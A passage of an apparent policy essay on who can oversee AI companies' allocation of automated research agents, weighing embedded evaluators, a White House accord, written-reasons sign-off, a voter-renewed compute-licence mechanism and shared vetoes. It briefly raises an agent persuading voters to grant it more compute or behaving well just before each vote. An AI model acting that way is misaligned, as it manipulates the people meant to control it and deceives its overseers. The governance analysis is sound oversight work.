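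Employees may also be reluctant to talk. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees in October for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two said they believed the real reason was their communication with outside evaluators. One of them, Mikita Balesni, said former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed this account. Whoever is right, an employee who has read about the dismissals may hesitate to tell an assessor about a missile project.

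None of OpenAI's four assessments covers how the company divides its research effort. Apollo might come across the missile project while checking whether agents disobey, but agents told to design missiles would be obeying. Anthropic's evaluators have a better chance of noticing such a project, since the company plans to let them monitor its compute allocation. Executives at either company could still go ahead despite objections. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if their findings have little influence on decisions.

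### The White House Accord

The six companies that signed the White House Accord in September made similar promises. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (September 2026) that the accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Trump called it "morally binding", but it has no legal force.

OpenAI says its embedded assessments support its commitments under the accord. Mowshowitz thinks they may well satisfy the accord, even though they don't satisfy Altman's promise. A company could therefore comply with the accord with an auditor who examines safety controls but never asks what the automated researchers are working on.

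The board committee might have more influence over the agenda because directors can overrule a chief executive. But Mark Zuckerberg at Meta and Elon Musk at SpaceX can replace any director who does so, so a committee at either company could block the missile project only for as long as the chief executive let it.

The accord could still lead to something stronger, because Congress would find it easier to regulate existing auditors than to create the whole system during a crisis. The danger is that companies and officials treat the voluntary version as sufficient. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that companies still have considerable control over what outsiders see, which risks they investigate and what reaches the public.

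### Reasons and a signature

Judges regularly review decisions by agencies that know far more than they do about drugs, pesticides or power plants. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, suggests borrowing from the law that governs this review. A judge may not know whether an agency has set the right limit for a chemical, but can check whether the agency considered the evidence and gave its real reasons, not excuses made up afterwards. People a new rule would affect usually get to comment on it first.

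Caputo applies this to companies that let an AI system divide their red-teaming resources, the staff and compute they use to attack their own models to find weaknesses. The system would have to explain its choices, and a person would have to approve "huge shifts".

Caputo doesn't suggest this for a company's whole research agenda, but it could be extended to one. Before moving 10,000 agents from medical research to missile research, the company would have to write down its reasons, and somebody would have to sign them. The signature alone would add little, because people already make these decisions and the chief executive could sign their own plan. It would become a check if it had to come from somebody the chief executive couldn't dismiss.

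The written reasons could be useful even if the outside body had no veto. If the company claimed that its medical research had stalled, an auditor could check that claim against the medical team's recent results. If the company gave a vaguer reason, such as "strategic priorities", outsiders would know that it preferred not to explain. AI systems can easily produce plausible reasons, so the auditor would also need to see messages and drafts from before the decision.

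### An agent that needs permission to keep running

The most unusual proposal would let the people affected by an AI agent decide whether it gets any compute. *Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, 2026) describes a mechanism that gives an agent permission to run for one period at a time. Each period goes as follows.

1. An independent safety process certifies the most compute the agent may use, however popular it is. The company that runs the agent commits to the voting thresholds and deposits a bond.
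2. People whom the agent affects arrive one by one, after somebody has verified that each is a real and distinct person. They put credits behind running the agent or behind stopping it, and can see what others have already contributed.
3. At the deadline, the mechanism calculates the strength of each side and compares it with the thresholds.
4. If the supporters are far enough ahead, the agent receives a signed licence for a fixed amount of compute until a fixed date. The chips check the licence themselves and stop when it runs out.
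5. Hardware records confirm which model ran and how much compute it used. An auditor or a similar body decides whether the agent harmed anyone, and people can challenge and appeal the finding.
6. If the agent did cause harm, the company loses its bond to the objectors who suffered it. The next period then begins.

If the agent gets its licence, the credits pay for compute and oversight. If it doesn't, contributors get their credits back with a bonus, which is larger for those who contributed early. Without the bonus, many people might wait and hope that others would pay.

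The strength of a side that contributes *c*₁, *c*₂ and so on is

*S* = (√*c*₁ + √*c*₂ + … )².

This formula gives more weight to many small contributions than to one large one. In Chandra and colleagues' example, five supporters contribute 4 credits each and one objector contributes 36. The supporters contribute only 20 credits in total, but their combined strength is (5 × 2)² = 100 and the objector's is 36, so the supporters are ahead by 64.

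An agent needs a bigger lead to start than to continue, so that it doesn't keep switching on and off. Suppose the thresholds are 40 to start and 20 to continue. If a second objector contributes 4 credits, the objectors' strength rises to (6 + 2)² = 64 and the lead falls to 36, which is enough for a running agent to continue but not for a new one to start. If a third objector contributes 4 credits, the objectors' strength rises to 100, the lead falls to zero, and the agent has to stop. The supporters must also reach a minimum strength even if nobody objects, so that a few people can't authorise an agent just because nobody else was paying attention.

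A larger lead earns the agent more compute, but only up to the certified ceiling. In symbols, the compute it receives is

min(Γ, *ρ*(*S*⁺ − *S*⁻)),

where Γ is the ceiling, *S*⁺ and *S*⁻ are the strengths of the supporters and objectors, and *ρ* is a function that converts the lead into compute.

Chandra and colleagues prove that the agent runs exactly when its support, weighted for breadth in this way, clears the thresholds. The proof assumes that everyone knows how much the agent matters to everyone else and will contribute up to roughly what the outcome is worth to them, but real voters may do neither. The formula also depends heavily on checking identities. If the objector with 36 credits could pose as nine people with 4 each, their strength would rise from 36 to 324.

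The mechanism is only for agents that meet several conditions. The agent must affect an identifiable group that has a legitimate claim to decide, and some members must want the agent while others oppose it. It must run repeatedly and need more compute to do more. Its mistakes must be reversible, and somebody must be able to establish afterwards whether it did harm. Chandra and colleagues consider chatbots for the general public a poor fit, and they expressly exclude weapons, so their voters would never decide on the missile project.

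The mechanism suits a shared scientific laboratory much better. If hospitals and universities jointly owned automated researchers, their members could decide whether a medical agent should continue. If there were one agent for cancer and another for malaria, members could use the same method to divide compute between them according to how much support each had. That would give members a real share in choosing the research agenda, though Chandra and colleagues model only a single agent.

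Whoever can sign the licences has the final authority, so the paper suggests that a regulator hold the signing key or that several representatives split it. Unlike an ordinary public project such as a bridge, a capable agent might persuade its voters to give it more compute, or behave especially well just before each vote. The paper proposes some precautions, such as basing compensation on verified outcomes instead of opinion, but leaves the agent's influence over voters as its central unsolved problem.

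### What each body could do about the missiles

The table applies the four questions to the missile project, assuming that each arrangement works as its designers intend.

| Arrangement | Would it learn of the move? | In time? | Could it block the move? | Who controls it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overseeing board for internal use | Yes, from usage reviews | Yes, if it reviews use daily | Yes, if its policy limits the purposes | The company or a government |
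| Authority divided among several parties | Yes, from reports on who uses AI for what | If companies report often | Yes, for whoever holds a veto | No single party |
| Embedded evaluators at Anthropic | Probably, if they monitor compute by subject | Possibly | No | Their own organisations, on terms agreed with Anthropic |
| Embedded assessors at OpenAI | Only by chance | Only during their stay | No | Their own organisations, on terms agreed with OpenAI |
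| Accord's auditor and board committee | The committee might | Possibly | Only if the directors can defy the executive | Mostly the company |
| Written reasons and sign-off, extended to research agendas | Yes | Yes, if approval comes first | Yes, for whoever has to sign | Caputo doesn't say |
| Compute licences that voters renew | Excluded, because it concerns weapons | – | – | Whoever holds the signing key |

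The evaluators now working inside companies have no power to block anything, and the arrangements that could stop the project have been proposed but not put in place. Hardly any of these bodies could order the agents back to work on medicine.

### Who pays the overseers, and who appoints them?

An overseer that depends on a company for money may avoid offending it. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company or depend on it financially. But according to Tom's Guide, Anthropic pays for Accenture's work, and the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture is large enough to survive losing Anthropic as a customer, but the team that runs the joint business might not survive the loss.

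Independent funding makes it harder for a company to put pressure on an outside evaluator. The evaluator METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, so no company can easily leave it short of money. A company can still refuse to invite it back, which may be just as serious for an evaluator. Instead of choosing their own evaluators, companies could pay into a common fund and let somebody else choose.

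If the government chooses what automated AI researchers work on, it could also capture the body overseeing that choice. Officials who wanted missile research would be unlikely to appoint a board that opposed it. The defence department has already excluded Anthropic for keeping restrictions on its model. Forethought proposes involving the legislature and all the major parties as well as the president's officials, so that a party that loses an election can still see what the company is doing.

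### Secrets, expertise and delay

Every outsider with access is another person somebody could steal secrets from. METR reported two security incidents of its own in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public AI models, and in the other they systematically probed its public systems. METR believes the attackers obtained no sensitive information. OpenAI keeps its assessors in a secure environment on its own premises, which lowers the risk of theft but also makes it easier for the company to control what they see. An overseer of research allocation could do much of its job with a list of projects, their purposes and their compute, and wouldn't need model weights or training methods.

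Outsiders may also know too little to judge the research. This is a strong objection to letting a board choose between two ways of training a model, but a much weaker one when the choice is between vaccines and missiles. For technical questions, the board could hire experts or use AI systems from a different company. It could also act like Caputo's judges, who can reject an agency's decision for bad reasoning without having to make a better one themselves.

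Delay is a more serious problem when rivals are close behind. In the arrival-time model with an equally large rival that starts six months later, the leader's defence arrives eight weeks before the rival's weapon. If an outside body spent ten weeks deciding whether the leader could start on the defence, the weapon would come first. The body should therefore require approval only for moves into dangerous fields, and let protective work begin at once. Some projects, such as research on how a pathogen evades vaccines, will be both dangerous and protective.

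It also matters what happens when the overseer misses a deadline, just as it mattered to Oregon's voters what happened when they rejected a school budget. If silence counts as approval, a company can flood a small board with applications and wait for the deadlines to pass. But if it counts as refusal, the board can block a project without explaining why. For a weapon, refusal seems the safer default because a mistaken delay does less damage than a mistaken start.

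### Dividing the veto

An overseer with a veto over every frontier company could favour one company over its rivals, or quietly allow its friends to do what it forbade everyone else. Giving an overseer this authority would only change who holds the concentrated power.

Several overseers could share the veto, and the voting rule matters a great deal. Suppose there are three independent overseers, and each wrongly approves 10% of dangerous projects and wrongly refuses 10% of harmless ones. If all three have to approve a project, they let through only 0.1% of dangerous projects but block 27% of harmless ones. If two approvals are enough, they let through 2.8% of dangerous projects and block 2.8% of harmless ones. Under the majority rule, a company or government that has captured one overseer also needs a second to agree before it can approve or block a project.

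These numbers are invented, and real overseers' mistakes would be less independent than those in the calculation. The overseers might all rely on the same company documents, or ask the same AI model to summarise them. A different person would also need to appoint each overseer, because a president who chose two of the three would control the vote.
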